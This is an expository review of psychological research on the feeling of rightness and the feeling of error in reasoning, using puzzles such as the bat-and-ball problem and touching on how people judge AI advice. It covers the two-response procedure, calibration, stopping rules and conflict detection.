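# Feelings of rightness and error in judging AI advice

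## What the two feelings are

The feeling of rightness is the degree to which the first answer that comes to mind feels correct. The feeling of error is a person's sense that something went wrong in their thinking, often without knowing what. Psychologists study both as part of metacognition, the processes by which people monitor and steer their own thinking. Both feelings can arise before a person checks an answer, and they may influence whether the person checks it.

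In the stock example, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, and it feels right. But as Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) explain, if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20. If the ball costs x cents, the bat costs x + 100, so x + (x + 100) = 110, which gives 2x = 10 and x = 5. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

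The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who introduced the problem in 2002, attributed the error to the fact that $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and 10 cents, and that 10 cents is a plausible size for the answer (quoted in the blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*). Another explanation is that people replace "costs a dollar more than the ball" with the simpler "costs a dollar". If so, 10 cents is the correct answer to a slightly different question, which may be why it feels right. In *Feelings of error in reasoning* (2014), Gangemi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Mancini gave an Italian version of the problem to 145 students. Only 30% solved it, and 100 of the 102 wrong answers were 10 cents, so people were not guessing at random.

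Someone working on this problem can have three experiences that are easy to confuse. The feeling of rightness is how right 10 cents feels when it first comes to mind. A moment later, perhaps after writing the answer down, the person may sense that something is wrong without being able to say what. This is the feeling of error. Confidence is the person's stated probability that an answer is correct, usually given after they finish thinking, such as "90% sure it's 10 cents."

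### When each one occurs

The usual classification of these experiences comes from *Meta-Reasoning*, a 2017 review by the psychologists Rakefet Ackerman and Valerie Thompson. The review orders them by when they arise in solving a problem. The table follows that order, with a separate row for the feeling of error, which is hard to tie to one moment.

| Point in the work | What the person senses or estimates | What the person may then do |
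|---|---|---|
| Reading the problem | Whether it looks solvable | Try, give up or get help |
| First answer comes to mind | Feeling of rightness | Give that answer or reconsider |
| Working on it | Intermediate confidence in each candidate answer | Give the current answer or try another strategy |
| During the work or just after it | Feeling of error | Perhaps go back over the work |
| Choosing an answer | Final confidence | Give the answer, say "don't know" or seek help |

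The "perhaps" is there because, when Ackerman and Thompson wrote, experiments on the feeling of error had not let people revise their answers, so nobody could say whether the feeling made them do so.

Their example is an engineer designing a bridge. Her first design feels only moderately right, so she looks for a better one. The second is better, but she is still not confident enough to settle on it. After more thought she realizes it was bothering her because it will go over budget. She now has a strong feeling of error and calls a colleague about other materials. They turn out to work, and she finishes confident. Unlike most people who get the bat and ball problem wrong, the engineer finds out what the trouble is, but a feeling of error does not require this. Fernandez Cruz, Arango-Muñoz and Volz (2016), in *Oops, scratch that! Monitoring one's own errors during mental calculation*, describe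 it as the experience that something went wrong, arising during the mental work or right after it.

### Monitoring and control

Monitoring means assessing how well one's own thinking is going, and control means starting, continuing, changing or stopping mental effort in response. Ackerman and Thompson compare the pair to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature in the background and signals the furnace to start or stop. Similarly, feeling certain lets a person stop thinking and act, while feeling uncertain makes the person hesitate, look for more information or change approach.

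They also give a more everyday example, in which a visitor to Paris memorizes the name of the station where she has to change trains. Reading the map and planning the route are the thinking itself. On the train, she notices two stations with similar names and doubts that she remembered the right one. Doubting her memory is monitoring, and asking another passenger is control.

The thermostat comparison slightly overstates how well people can judge correctness, though. A thermostat contains a thermometer, but people have no instrument for measuring whether an answer is correct. They infer it from cues, commonly fluency, which is the ease with which something is read, recalled or worked out. These cues may work well enough until something other than correctness affects them, much as a thermostat in a window misreads the room's temperature when the sun shines on it.

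When an answer comes from another person or an AI system, control means accepting it, checking it or setting it aside. Suspending judgment means declining to answer because one does not know enough. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

### Intuition and deliberation

Intuition is fast, low-effort thinking that yields a first answer. Deliberation is slower, effortful thinking that may revise it. The standard form of dual-process theory treats these as two different kinds of process. It holds that in the bat-and-ball problem, intuition produces 10 cents by default, and only people who go on to deliberate reach 5 cents. The mistake has little to do with arithmetic, and *Metareasoning* (Ball and Richardson, 2025) gives an example without any. A person with a single match walks into a dark room that holds an oil lamp, a newspaper and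 some wood. Which should the person light first? The lamp comes to mind, but the correct answer is the match.

A 2019 study by Bago and De Neys, cited by Ball and Richardson, counts against the simple version of the theory. On problems like the bat and ball, most participants who were right after reflecting had already been right when they had to answer under extreme time pressure or with their minds partly occupied. Some theorists now think that several intuitions compete from the start, while others think there is only one kind of process, which runs faster or slower.

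The feeling of rightness has a place in theories of reasoning with or without competing intuitions. In a book chapter also titled *Meta-Reasoning*, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) argue that some answers plainly arrive sooner than others, and that people sometimes change an early answer and sometimes keep it. Any theory has to explain when people do each, and how they come to be satisfied with an answer. Theories with competing intuitions must also explain conflict detection, which is sensing that an answer clashes with another answer or with a principle one knows. Both correct and incorrect first answers can feel right.

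### Feelings and judgments

A metacognitive feeling comes from an automatic evaluation of one's own thinking, while a metacognitive judgment comes from explicit, deliberate reasoning about it. *Metacognitive Feelings* (Fernández Velasco and Loev, 2024) illustrates the feelings with a British television quiz in which contestants press a buzzer before the host has finished the question. The contestant feels that they know the answer and presses before it has come to mind. Such feelings are pleasant or unpleasant to some degree, and a person can be only barely aware of them.

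Newman and Thompson (2023) write in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring* that people probably cannot identify the origins of the feeling through introspection, but are at least partly aware of the feeling itself. People can therefore report it, even though they usually cannot tell where it came from.

Someone solving the bat-and-ball problem has a feeling if 10 cents just seems right, but makes a judgment if they add $0.05 to $1.05, get $1.10 and conclude that 5 cents is correct. Someone who thinks, "I always fall for trick questions, so this is probably wrong," is also making a judgment.

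A report of being 90% sure doesn't show whether the person checked the sum or simply likes the look of the answer. Most studies of people working with AI have measured how sure people end up, so they give only indirect evidence about how right an answer felt when it first appeared.

The feeling itself is hard to measure. Fernandez Cruz and colleagues gave people two seconds to say whether they felt they had made an error, so that they had little time to recalculate. Gangemi and colleagues instead used a questionnaire after each problem. They concede that their participants may have reported a lingering impression, or may have had the feeling only because they were asked.

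### The two-response procedure

The main tool for studying the feeling of rightness is an experiment in which people answer every problem twice. It runs like this:

1. The participant reads a problem and gives the first answer that comes to mind. Experimenters often set a deadline or add a second mental task, to leave little room for reconsidering, and they normally ask the participant to confirm that this really was the first answer.
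2. The participant rates how right that answer felt. A typical scale runs from 1, for guessing, to 7, for certainty. Wang and Thompson (2019), in *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness*, used 0 to 100.
3. The participant returns to the same problem and takes as long as necessary.
4. The participant gives a final answer, which may or may not be the same. The experimenter can ask for final confidence at this point.

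Researchers record how long the participant spends on the second attempt, called rethinking time, and whether the answer changes. The rating in step 2 predicts both. People who feel strongly that they are right tend to rethink briefly and keep their answer.

Ackerman and Thompson consider the evidence good that forcing people to commit early does not change what they say later. In one variant, Wang and Thompson measured only the wish to reconsider, by asking participants whether they would like another try and never giving them one. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) applied the procedure to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, which most people answer without noticing that it was Noah.

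### Where the terms came from

Newman and Thompson credit the feeling of rightness to a book chapter that Thompson published in 2009. She proposed that a quick answer comes with a feeling about it, and that the strength of the feeling affects whether the person thinks any further. Gangemi and colleagues instead credit the label to a 2009 paper by Prowse Turner and Thompson. Thompson and two colleagues tested the proposal with the two-response procedure in 2011.

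Researchers on reasoning began studying the feeling of error a few years later, in several studies between 2014 and 2016. Gangemi and colleagues quote the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who had already written in 1994 that people who face problems of this sort often know that something is not working. To measure the feeling, Gangemi and colleagues adapted a questionnaire that clinicians had used to record obsessive-compulsive patients' experience of things being "not just right". Fernandez Cruz and colleagues then studied the feeling in mental calculation. They also drew on research into slips of action, such as pressing the wrong key, which had developed its own methods without contact with research on reasoning.

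When Ackerman and Thompson reviewed the evidence, nobody had settled whether the feeling of error is separate from the feeling of rightness or just a very low level of it. Newman and Thompson treat the two as ends of one spectrum, from completely right to completely wrong. Gangemi and colleagues also call the feeling of error the inverse of the feeling of rightness, but they suspect that different cues produce it.

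Being unsure of an answer seems to differ from being sure that it is wrong. Newman and Thompson ask whether Edinburgh is the capital of Botswana. A reader who has never heard of Gaborone, the actual capital, will still feel strongly that it is not Edinburgh. Here the person asking supplies the answer, so people can feel strongly that an answer is wrong even when they did not produce it.

### Calibration and resolution

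A feeling or a confidence rating can be accurate in two ways, and a person can have one kind of accuracy without the other. Calibration is the match between average confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Resolution, which some researchers call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence or a feeling separates correct answers from wrong ones.

Someone who answers ten questions, says "70% sure" every time and gets seven right is perfectly calibrated. But their ratings have no resolution, because the three wrong answers get the same 70% as the seven right ones, so the ratings don't help in deciding which answers to check. Suppose a second person gets five out of ten right, and says 95% for each right answer and 85% for each wrong one. They are badly overconfident, with average confidence of 90% against 50% correct. Yet their ratings are far more useful for deciding what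 to check, because rechecking every answer rated below 90% would catch all five mistakes.

In experiments by Mata that Ball and Richardson review, people were too confident in their wrong answers to problems like the bat and ball, though they were even more confident in their right ones. They were also about as confident in those wrong answers as in their correct answers to general-knowledge questions. The same level of confidence can therefore mean quite different things in different tasks.

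The same distinction applies in research on AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on people who learned with or without an AI assistant, compared the test scores that 704 participants predicted with their actual scores. It separately measured how well their confidence distinguished right from wrong answers. On average, people in every group scored higher than they had predicted, and their confidence distinguished right from wrong answers better than chance. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups.

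Improving one kind of accuracy does not necessarily improve the other. Ackerman and Thompson describe a study in which university students trained on difficult syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The training made the students less overconfident, but they got no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

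## What a feeling of rightness responds to and what it controls

The main evidence that the feeling of rightness predicts rethinking comes from *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition* (Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook, 2011). The researchers ran the two-response procedure on four kinds of problem: conditional reasoning (60 participants), a three-term version of it (48), base rates (128) and syllogisms (64).

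Conditional problems ask what follows from an "if" statement. Ackerman and Thompson give one with nonsense words, so that nobody can rely on what they already know. If someone glebs, then they are brandup. A person is brandup. Does the person gleb? One cannot tell, because the person could be brandup for some other reason, although it is tempting to answer yes.

Base-rate problems give a description that points to one answer and a statistic that points to another. Suppose 995 accountants and 5 poets attend a conference. One attendee, picked at random, carries a notebook everywhere and talks in metaphors. The description suggests a poet, but even if it fits poets 20 times as often as accountants, the odds that the attendee is a poet are 5 × 20 to 995, or about a 9% chance.

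On all four tasks, a weaker feeling of rightness went with longer rethinking and a higher probability of changing the answer. People felt more right about first answers that they had produced quickly. Since the pattern appeared on every task, it is probably not specific to one kind of puzzle. But it is a correlation, because Thompson and her colleagues measured the feeling and did not manipulate its strength, so something else could have caused both the weak feeling and the extra thinking.

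### Problems that suggest two answers

In the conference problem, the description and the numbers suggest different answers. If the conference had 995 poets and 5 accountants, they would suggest the same answer. Researchers call these conflict and non-conflict problems, and compare them to find out whether people sense the conflict.

Thompson and Johnson (2014), in *Conflict, Metacognition, and Analytic Thinking*, measured the IQ of 103 people and gave them both versions of several reasoning tasks, using the two-response procedure. First answers felt less right on the conflict problems to people with high and low IQ scores alike. People with high scores showed a larger difference between the two kinds of problem in how long they rethought and how often they changed their answers. Their rethinking did not give them an advantage in correct answers over people with low scores.

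Several studies find similar effects. Ghasemi (2022) notes that people are slower and less confident when an argument's logic conflicts with their beliefs, whether they give the logical answer or the biased one. The effect persists when experimenters leave people little chance to think analytically, so at least some of this sensitivity to conflict seems to arise before much deliberation.

People feel less right about conflict problems, which are harder, and this is the best evidence that the feeling carries useful information. But a person can feel less right about the poet than about an easy question and still feel right enough to say "poet" and move on.

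### Fluency and other cues

Fluency is the best-established cue behind the feeling. In the research Ackerman and Thompson review, answers that come to mind quickly feel right whether or not they are. Trusting quick answers is a reasonable rule of thumb. Most people know 2 + 2 at once but need a while for 17 × 24, and they make more mistakes on the multiplication. The rule fails when a wrong answer also comes quickly, as 10 cents does in the bat-and-ball problem.

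The same thing happens in Wason's selection task. People see four cards and decide which to turn over to test a rule, such as "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other." Many choose the A and the 3 because both appear in the rule. Turning over the 3 is pointless, since the rule allows any letter behind it. They should turn over the A and the card with a different number, because an A on the back of that card would break the rule. In one two-response experiment, 104 people made these decisions one card at a time. They were faster to choose the cards named in the rule than to give other answers, felt more right about those choices and rethought them less.

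In these experiments, speed might just be a sign of something else that makes an answer feel right, so Topolinski and Reber (2010) controlled the speed themselves. They showed people a problem, such as an anagram or an equation, followed by a proposed solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. The solution appeared after 50, 150 or 300 milliseconds. People judged both right and wrong solutions correct more often after 50 milliseconds than after either longer delay.

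Because the experimenters controlled the delay, this is causal evidence that timing affects whether an answer seems correct. It is not quite evidence about the feeling of rightness as Thompson measures it, because participants judged whether somebody else's solution was correct instead of rating how right their own felt.

Feelings of rightness seem to depend on how easily the answer comes to mind rather than on how long the whole response takes, including the time to enter it. *Speed of Response does not Affect Feelings of Rightness in Reasoning* reports two experiments in which varying only the physical part of the response made no difference to feelings of rightness.

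Other cues can also mislead people. Ackerman and Thompson give the example of two anagrams of "whine", the pronounceable HIWEN and the unpronounceable HNWEI. People judge pronounceable anagrams to be easier to solve, but such anagrams are harder. People make this judgment before they have any answer, so it is related to the feeling of rightness but distinct from it.

Familiar subject matter has a similar effect. It can make people worse at logic problems, because they answer from what they know about the subject instead of from the premises. Yet people are more confident with familiar material, and experimenters can raise their confidence just by exposing them to the material beforehand. Most of this evidence is about confidence, so it is only indirect evidence of how right the first answer felt.

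Misleading cues affect whether people choose to answer, as well as their confidence ratings. *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people could answer "I don't know". They did so about 25% of the time on word puzzles without an obvious wrong answer, but only 7% of the time on misleading problems like the bat and ball, where only about 35% of the answers they gave were correct. They had more reason to hold back on the misleading problems, but their confidence stayed high.

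### The Diminishing Criterion Model

A weak first feeling of rightness may start a person thinking, but something must also make them stop. The simplest proposal is that people set a target, such as 80% confidence, and keep thinking until they reach it. If so, they should be about as confident in answers they give after five seconds as in answers they give after a minute.

They do not. Slower answers usually come with lower confidence. In the first experiments in *It's Time to Opt Out*, in which people completed verbal analogies, the average correlation between time and confidence in submitted answers ranged from −.29 to −.40 across four groups. (A correlation of 0 would mean no relation, and −1 a perfect inverse one.)

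Ackerman thinks that fluency cannot fully explain the correlation between time and confidence. On the fluency account, people notice that an answer took a long time and conclude that it is probably wrong. If they based their confidence only on effort, the correlation should be very strong, but it is moderate. She proposes instead the Diminishing Criterion Model, in which confidence tends to rise as a person works, while the confidence they require before answering falls. They answer when the two meet, or when they reach the limit of the time they are willing to spend.

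Suppose, for example, that a person requires 90% confidence at first and lowers the requirement by half a percentage point every second, so after t seconds they require (90 − 0.5t)%. They spend at most two minutes on any problem.

| Problem | How confidence develops | When the person stops | Confidence required at that point | Actual confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | An answer arrives after 10 seconds at 88% | 10 seconds | 85% | 88% |
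| B | Starts at 30% and rises a quarter of a point per second | 80 seconds | 50% | 50% |
| C | Stays at 25% | 120 seconds, the time limit | 30% | 25% |

In problem B, the person stops when 30 + 0.25t equals 90 − 0.5t, at t = 80, with 50% confidence. They would have rejected a 50% answer at 10 seconds, when they still required 85%. If they had held out for 85%, they would have needed 220 seconds on problem B, and only the time limit would have stopped them on problem C. Across the three problems, the longer the person worked, the less confident they were when they stopped, even though their confidence never fell while they were working.

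Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, tested the model's prediction about what happens during the work by asking 44 students to rate their confidence repeatedly while they solved word puzzles. Each puzzle gave three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and asked for a fourth that goes with all of them ("apple"). The first rating scale appeared after three seconds, then another every 15 seconds. Half the students could also answer "don't know".

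Students' confidence rose as they worked, but they still ended up less confident in their slow answers than in their fast ones. In one group, the first confidence ratings on the second-fastest quarter of the puzzles averaged 33 out of 100, and the students kept thinking. Their final ratings on the slowest quarter also averaged 33, but this time they submitted their answers.

The pattern was much the same among the 22 students who could answer "don't know", so the students probably did not give these weak answers only because they had to write something. Of the 22, 19 used the option at least once, and they waited an average of 57 seconds before using it. In a second experiment, which used misleading problems, confidence again declined with time, and only 6 of 20 people with a "don't know" option ever used it.

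These results do not rule out fluency. The first rating predicted how long a person would take and how confident they would end up, as one would expect if people sense early that an answer is not coming easily. Fluency could set the starting point, while the falling requirement explains why people eventually settle for an answer they don't much trust.

Ackerman has since added another stopping rule, under which people give up when their confidence falls below a certain level. This level does not seem to fall with time. Among 42 students in the first of her new experiments, average confidence was 73% in the answers they submitted and 30% in those they withheld. For withheld answers, time and confidence were almost unrelated (an average correlation of .10, not reliably different from zero). If the person in the table gave up when their confidence was below 30%, they could abandon problem C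 almost immediately and save nearly two minutes.

Each student withheld only three or four answers on average, so the individual correlations are very noisy. But the average correlation was also close to zero in two larger online groups, which makes it more believable that the level doesn't change with time. About 30% of the answers the students withheld were correct.

People can also spend too long on a judgment. Ackerman and Thompson cite evidence that people often gather more information than they need, even when they have to pay for it and it is objectively useless. A person waiting to feel sure enough may keep gathering information as long as it makes them feel surer, whether or not it makes them more likely to be right.

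Confidence also affects whether people act on an answer once they have reached it. In experiments covered by the same review, people chose, for instance, whether to submit an answer for marking or treat a fictitious disease. Confident people acted on their decisions whether or not these were accurate, so overconfident people acted when they should have held back. Underconfident people failed to act even when they were right. These studies concern confidence in a decision already made, not the feeling that came with the first answer.

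### Does the feeling cause the rethinking?

In Thompson's account, an answer that comes easily feels right, and this feeling leads the person to stop thinking. Topolinski and Reber's experiment supports the first step, that ease makes an answer feel right. The second step is harder to show, because whatever weakens the feeling may also prompt more thinking in some other way.

Wang and Thompson (2019) made the most direct attempt to find out, in four experiments that are also the subject of a master's thesis, *Examining the Role of Feeling of Rightness with Anchoring*. They tried to change the feeling without changing fluency by using an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates toward it (in some cases 10% or 20%). Participants solved syllogisms, rated how right each answer felt and said whether they would like to answer again. As a control, two of the experiments left out the rating.

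The anchor changed the ratings of rightness, but not how quickly answers came to mind or how often people wanted to answer again. When an answer came slowly, people felt less right about it and were more likely to want another try.

This result is a problem for the idea that the feeling controls whether people want to reconsider. If it did, people whose ratings went down should have wanted more second tries. Slow answers may separately produce a weak feeling and a wish to reconsider, with neither causing the other. But an anchor might also change the number people write down without changing how they feel, much as a high asking price can raise someone's estimate of a house's value without making them like the house more. In that case, the experiment did not test the feeling. Saying that one would like another try also takes little effort, so it may not show who would actually reconsider.

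Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre (2007) proposed that people trust their intuitions less and think harder when a problem is hard to read. In their best-known experiment, Princeton students who read the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones in a poor font averaged 2.45 out of 3 correct, compared with 1.90 for students who read them in a clear font. If this result held up, using a poor font would be a very easy way to make people more careful.

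The finding that people solve problems more accurately when the text is hard to read has mostly not held up. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues (2013) report trying to repeat it in three laboratories. Hard-to-read versions improved accuracy only on problems like the bat and ball, and only among people of high cognitive ability. Alter and his co-authors replied that the problems were too hard for less selective samples. Thompson and colleagues answered that one of their samples, from a prestigious university, had scored about as well as the original Princeton students, and that even in that sample only the students with higher test scores benefited.

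In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it. They found no effect on the number of problems solved, overall or among people of higher ability. The pooled evidence is much stronger than any one experiment, so the exception for high-ability people is probably not real either.

In three of the four failed replications where Thompson and colleagues measured response time, people thought for longer about the hard-to-read problems, and not just because they took longer to read them. Yet their feelings of rightness and final confidence were no weaker, and most people kept the same answers. The researchers guess that a poor font causes a vague unease that makes people think for longer, but that most people spend the extra time justifying the answer they already have.

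Researchers who compared two fonts conclude that ease of reading and ease of answering are different things. A clear font does not bring an answer to mind any sooner, and in their data people gave their first answer equally quickly in both fonts. Ease of answering affected the feeling of rightness, while ease of reading affected only the time people spent.

So the anchor changed the ratings but not the wish to reconsider, while thinking time varied with the fonts even though the ratings stayed the same. The feeling of rightness still predicts when people will rethink, so they can use it to tell which of their answers they are likely to leave unchecked. But it can't be the only thing that starts people thinking, and these experiments don't establish whether it does so at all.

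### Competing intuitions

A more basic puzzle is what starts deliberation. In classic dual-process theory, deliberation corrects faulty intuitions. But a person would seem to have to deliberate already to know that an intuition needs correcting. *Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation* describes this as a system that has to trigger itself.

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) traces the puzzle to the assumption that some answers are available only through deliberation. He reviews evidence against this assumption and proposes that intuition can produce both the correct answer and the tempting wrong one. In his account, a person who has both in mind can sense the conflict without working out which is right, and starts to deliberate when the conflict makes them uncertain enough.

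In a simple example, each intuition has a strength from 0 to 1, uncertainty is 1 minus the difference between the two strengths, and a person deliberates whenever uncertainty exceeds 0.5. For someone new to the bat-and-ball problem, 10 cents might have a strength of 0.9 and 5 cents a strength of 0.2. Uncertainty is then 0.3, so they answer 10 cents. With some practice, 5 cents might rise to 0.8, which raises uncertainty to 0.9, and they stop to think. With a great deal of practice, 10 cents might fade to 0.2, which lowers uncertainty to 0.4, and they would answer 5 cents without deliberating. The novice and the expert answer equally quickly, but only the expert is right.

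De Neys's article appeared with more than 30 commentaries. In theirs, Newman and Thompson objected that research on the feeling of rightness had already addressed how people start and stop deliberating. Their question about whether Edinburgh is the capital of Botswana is also a problem for an account based only on competition, since a reader can be sure Edinburgh is wrong without having any other city in mind. In their commentary, *We Know What Stops You From Thinking Forever*, Ackerman and Morsanyi argued that if people stopped only on reaching a fixed level of certainty, they would never stop working on a problem they could not solve. Ackerman repeats this argument in her 2026 paper. Either a time limit or a required level of certainty that falls over time avoids the problem.

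Until recently, few researchers had tested De Neys's proposal by varying the strength of the competing intuitions. *Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation* reports an experiment that did so, in which 263 people each completed six conditions. It used base-rate problems, but some of the descriptions brought to mind two groups instead of one. In the conference example, such a description might add that the attendee who talks in metaphors also keeps every receipt. The base rate could then favor either group.

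When there was more conflict, people paid more attention to the base rate, took longer and were less confident. The researchers created the conflict themselves, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation. De Neys's account predicts this result, but Thompson's predicts much the same, since conflict weakens the feeling of rightness and a weak feeling goes with more thinking. Because confidence fell as people took longer, the experiment cannot show whether conflict starts deliberation directly or through a feeling.

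The two accounts may also be more compatible than the argument between them suggests. A feeling of rightness could simply be how it feels when one intuition is much stronger than the others, in which case De Neys would have explained where the feeling comes from.

### Doubt as an emotion

In *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual-Process Reasoning*, Cortial, Prado and Caparos argue that emotion helps trigger deliberation. They propose that this emotion is doubt, which they treat as an unpleasant state related to confusion and anxiety, and not just as an estimate that one might be wrong. They think people deliberate to get rid of this doubt.

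*Why thinking hard feels bad* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments that tested the idea. Both used syllogisms such as "All primates have legs, humans have legs, therefore humans are primates." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, since the same argument would also prove that birds are primates. In the first experiment, hundreds of people had ten seconds for each problem and then rated whether they felt blocked or confused and whether thinking about it was unpleasant. They reported more doubt on problems where logic and belief conflicted.

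The second experiment used the two-response procedure and gave people less than three seconds for their first answer. People who felt more doubt about that answer thought for longer afterward, changed it more often and were more likely to say that they had reflected. Those with mild doubt tended to think briefly and keep their answer, while those with intense doubt thought for much longer and often changed it.

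Pennycook had already distinguished these two outcomes in a three-stage model of reasoning. A problem brings several intuitions to mind, and if the person detects a conflict between them, they deliberate. They may then find reasons for their first answer or reject it. According to Cortial and colleagues' results, stronger doubt makes rejection more likely. This would also fit the finding that the slight unease caused by hard-to-read fonts led to more thinking but not to different answers.

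However, the doubt experiments have the same weakness as the early work on the feeling of rightness. The problems that produced more doubt also had more conflict, so conflict could have caused the unpleasant feeling and the extra thinking separately. The experiments also relied on self-reports and used only one kind of puzzle. Finally, researchers who study the feeling of rightness have described it as an emotional response to an easy answer, so doubt may be no more than a weak feeling of rightness with its unpleasantness made explicit.

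To help test whether competing intuitions prompt deliberation directly or through the feeling of rightness, researchers could vary the strength of the losing intuition while keeping the speed of the first answer the same. If people rethink for longer even though the answer feels just as right, then competition can start deliberation without the feeling. If they rethink for longer only when the answer feels less right, the feeling is probably part of the process.

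To test whether the unpleasantness of doubt makes people rethink their answers, researchers would need to change how unpleasant doubt feels while keeping the problems the same. For example, they could tell half the participants that a hum in the room makes many people uneasy, so that those participants could blame the hum for their discomfort. If this group rethought less than the other participants but rated their first answers as feeling no more right, the unpleasantness itself would appear to drive deliberation. If they rethought just as much and reported that the hum explained their unease, doubt would look more like a side effect of a difficult problem.

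## What a feeling of error can detect

A feeling of error is a useful warning only if people have it more strongly when they are wrong than when they are right. Gangemi and colleagues tested this in two studies, using a version of the bat-and-ball problem about a stamp and an envelope. People worked out the answer themselves in the first study and chose between two supplied answers in the second. The second task is closer to judging an AI's answer.

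### Producing an answer and judging one

The 145 students in the first study also solved an easy version of the problem. A magazine and a banana cost €2.90 together, the magazine costs €2, and the students had to work out how much the banana costs. Because this version leaves out the words "more than", the answer that comes to mind is correct, and 97% of the students got it right.

After each problem, the students read a description of an "unpleasant sensation that I was not behaving exactly as I should". They rated from 0 to 4 how much of it they had felt, how intense it was, how unpleasant it had been and how unpleasant it still was. They also rated to what extent it came from not solving the problem properly, and to what extent it meant that something was wrong or incomplete. The six ratings add up to a score from 0 to 24.

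In the second study, 148 students from the same university chose between 5 cents and 10 cents and filled in the same questionnaire. They did about as well as the first group, with 34% correct compared with 30%.

| Task | Average feeling of error when wrong | Average when right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce an answer | 16.52 | 8.79 | 7.7 |
| Choose between two answers | 14.18 | about 11.3 | about 2.9 |

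In both studies, students who got the hard problem wrong had a stronger feeling of error than those who solved it. On the easy problem, the two groups' feelings of error were about equally low (2.01 and 2.39 in the first study), so the students who got the hard problem wrong did not simply doubt everything.

But the difference was much smaller when students judged supplied answers. Those who were wrong felt less error than in the first study, and those who were right felt more. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a random student who was wrong would have about an 88% chance of feeling more error than a random student who was right in the first study, but only about a 66% chance in the second, where 50% would mean the feeling didn't distinguish the two groups at all.

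Gangemi and colleagues suggest that 10 cents seems familiar when people see it in print. This could make the wrong choice more comfortable and make people who choose 5 cents doubt their answer. This is plausible, but the researchers ran the two tasks as separate studies and compared the results afterward. They did not assign students to the tasks at random, so some other difference between the groups could have contributed.

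Someone reading an AI's answer is also judging an answer they did not produce, so their feeling of error may be a less reliable guide than it is for their own work. This is an inference, since neither study involved an AI and the students' task was only loosely similar. They saw the correct answer next to the wrong one, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer and some reasons for it. Without another answer to compare it with, a wrong answer might cause even less unease.

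Students also had the feeling when they had made no mistake. Those who answered correctly still averaged 8.79, compared with about 2 on the easy problem. They may have been reacting to how tricky the problem was, or to having nearly written 10 cents. Anyone who treated every feeling of error as proof of a mistake would discard some correct answers.

The exact scores don't deserve much weight, because both studies used one type of problem and the students had no chance to correct their answers. The questionnaire may also have prompted the feeling, since it described the unpleasant sensation before asking about it.

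### Errors in mental calculation

Fernandez Cruz and colleagues measured the feeling of error with a quick arithmetic task, repeated many times. Participants saw three numbers and had at most 2.5 seconds to say whether the middle one was the average of the other two. It is for 12, 21 and 30, but not for 19, 25 and 29, where the average is 24. After each answer, participants said whether they felt they had made an error.

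The 28 people in the analysis got 74.2% of their answers right and reported a feeling of error after 21% of them. To see how well these reports tracked real mistakes, the researchers took the answers where the report was accurate, subtracted those where it was not, and divided by the total. The average result was 0.74. Applied literally, this formula means that the reports were accurate for 87% of answers and inaccurate for 13%. For every 100 answers, that works out roughly as follows:

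| | Reported a feeling of error | Reported none |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 17 | 9 |
| Right answers | 4 | 70 |

On these figures, people noticed about two-thirds of their mistakes and raised few false alarms. The score of 0.74 slightly overstates how well they did, because someone who never reported an error would still be accurate for 74 answers out of 100 and would score 0.48.

Right and wrong answers both took about 1.6 seconds on average, so people could not have spotted their mistakes just from how long they had taken. Difficulty did affect how many errors they reported in some cases. When the middle number was wrong but close to the average, as in 25, 31 and 35, people reported more errors than when it was far off, even if they had answered correctly.

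The researchers think that people also kept evaluating their answers after pressing the key. People took about a second to report an error and about 0.8 seconds to report that there was none, though the delay might also reflect surprise, since errors were fairly rare. If people were still checking, that would help explain why they did so well. A person who runs out of time on a sum may know the correct answer half a second later, whereas someone who answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem has usually finished thinking about it.

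Even when participants reported no feeling of error, they were less confident in their wrong answers. On a scale from 1 to 6, their confidence in these cases averaged 5.1 for right answers and 3.4 for wrong ones. Fernandez Cruz and colleagues conclude that signs of a mistake build up gradually, and that people report a feeling of error only when these signs pass some threshold. If so, mild doubt can be a sign of a mistake even when nothing feels clearly wrong.

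### Lower confidence in wrong answers

Research on conflict detection also suggests that people partly sense their mistakes. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (*Biased but in Doubt*, 2011) gave 247 students base-rate problems like the one about the poet and the accountants. When the description and the numbers conflicted, students went with the numbers only 20% of the time. They were about 10 percentage points less confident in their wrong answers than in their answers to matching problems without a conflict. The difference appeared even when the researchers looked only at the first problem each student solved, so it did not depend on practice.

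Another 147 students showed a drop of about the same size on a different kind of problem. For example, suppose Bill is punctual, unimaginative and good at mathematics. Is it more likely that he plays in a rock band, or that he is an accountant and plays in a rock band? Most people choose the second, but it can't be more likely, because anyone who fits the second description also fits the first.

People rarely put this kind of conflict into words. When De Neys and a colleague earlier asked people to think aloud about base-rate problems, those who relied on the description hardly ever mentioned the numbers. Yet brain scans showed more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region researchers associate with detecting conflict, when people worked on conflict problems, even when they answered wrongly. The drop in confidence suggests that this signal affects how people judge their answers.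 De Neys, Rossi and Houdé extended the argument to the bat-and-ball problem in 2013. People who answered 10 cents were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the easy version, which leaves out "more than".

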